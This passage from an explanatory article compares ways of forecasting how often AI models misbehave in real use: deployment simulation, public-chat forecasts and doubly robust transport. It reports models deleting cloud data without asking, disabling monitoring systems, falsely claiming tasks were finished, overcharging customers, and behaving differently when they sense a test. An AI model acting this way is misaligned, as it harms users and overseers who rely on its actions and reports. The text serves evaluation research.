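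When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, its rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to the real ones. This is more direct evidence that simulations can estimate failure rates than the judge's difficulty in telling simulated sessions from real ones, because a model could still fail at a different rate in realistic sessions. However, the sessions came from one company's employees, and GPT-5.4 probably followed paths similar to those in the original sessions.

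OpenAI has since used the method for newer models. Its GPT-5.5 card reports serious misaligned actions in about 0.01% of simulated coding tasks for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitor flagged serious misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system, in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a reduction of 53%, but with so few flags, the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 69% if we treat the two sets of results as independent.

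References to being tested appeared more often in Astra's reasoning than in Sol's, but the reduction was still about 57% among tasks where neither model's reasoning contained one. Both rates come from simulation, so the comparison doesn't show how often either model takes such actions in actual use. OpenAI also warns that internal coding tasks differ from its customers' tasks, and that the results do not directly measure safety outside the company.

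The percentages in the two cards are not comparable either, because OpenAI tracked 6 categories in the first and 11 in the second. Part of any rise could come from looking for more kinds of misbehaviour. To check a forecast, a developer has to keep the grader and the categories fixed until the deployed rate has been measured.

### Using public conversations instead

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, these forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but not reliable enough to choose between them.

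Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, although it helps a grader recognise deception. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The loss of accuracy probably depends on the behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a similar analysis with five OpenAI models and found that hiding the reasoning from the grader made errors for concealed uncertainty about three times as large.

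Their results also show where forecasts from old chats work badly. In 95% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of about 11 of the deployed rate. If a failure was forecast at 10 per 100,000, its deployed rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 110. Errors for the six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few extreme errors may explain much of that figure, since the average error for all misaligned behaviour was only a factor of 3.6. Still, WildChat would be a poor guide to agents, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

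The mix of conversations is a much bigger problem here than in OpenAI's own forecasts, so transport weights might help. An outside evaluator could use published figures on current ChatGPT use to give more weight to topics and tasks that have become more common since 2024. The two analyses used random samples of WildChat without this adjustment. However, weighting couldn't account for long tasks with tools, because WildChat lacks them.

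Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll generated replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. For 11 of those models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

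This agreement is surprising, but it is between two sets of tests, so it is only weak evidence about failure rates in deployment. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as invented facts or poor judgement about when to refuse. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using a different judge hardly changed the order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

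### Compared with a doubly robust estimate

The table compares deployment simulation with doubly robust transport.

| | Deployment simulation | Doubly robust transport |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the contexts | Random past conversations | Tests chosen by the evaluator |
| Needed from deployment | Full conversations that the new model can continue | Features of each conversation |
| Correction for the mix of contexts | Little or none if use stays the same | Transport weights and an outcome model |
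| Main assumption about behaviour | The model fails as often in the simulation as in use | The model fails as often in tests as in use, in each context |
| Untested contexts | New uses, excluded traffic and very rare situations | Anything the tests leave out |

Exchangeability is more plausible for the simulation than for hand-written tests, but the calculator hacking forecast shows that the assumption can still fail badly. Neither of the study's baselines was a transport estimator, so the study can't show whether simulation or transport is more accurate. The baseline that used difficult prompts was the closest to a transport estimator, but it converted benchmark scores to deployed rates with one line per category, fitted to three earlier models. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the prompts about non-violent crime, so this baseline forecast 0.7 per 100,000, about a sixteenth of the deployed rate.

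A developer could combine the two methods by releasing the new model to a small group of users first. The simulation would be the outcome model, and graded replies from the early users would supply the correction, weighted to account for how those users differ from everyone else. For calculator hacking, 20,000 replies from a representative group would have contained about seven cases, whereas the forecast implied about 0.3. That difference would have revealed the error before most people had the model. Correcting forecasts for much rarer failures would require a far larger group, and an early release exposes some users to the failures being measured.

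### Other comparisons with real use

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared agents' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. A doubly robust estimate based on those tests would therefore make the models look less safe than they are, so the odds multiplier in a sensitivity analysis should be below 1.

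The gap probably arose because models misunderstood what the tests were for. It was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it a specific purpose changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect purposes having opposite effects.

Tests and deployment may also differ in what counts as a failure. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a pass or fail result doesn't show how an agent reached it. They cite a finding that project maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, and describe agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. If the tests record only whether the assistant finished the task, but the developer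 wants to know how often it causes harm, F measures the wrong thing and the estimate will be wrong in every context.

OpenAI produced both the forecasts and the deployed rates in the main study, and there appears to be no independent replication. The researchers published an unfavourable result on their primary test, which makes the rest more credible. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) still lists deployment simulation among the company's methods. Some outside scrutiny is planned. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week project in which the research organisation's staff will work at OpenAI and assess how well its internal alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
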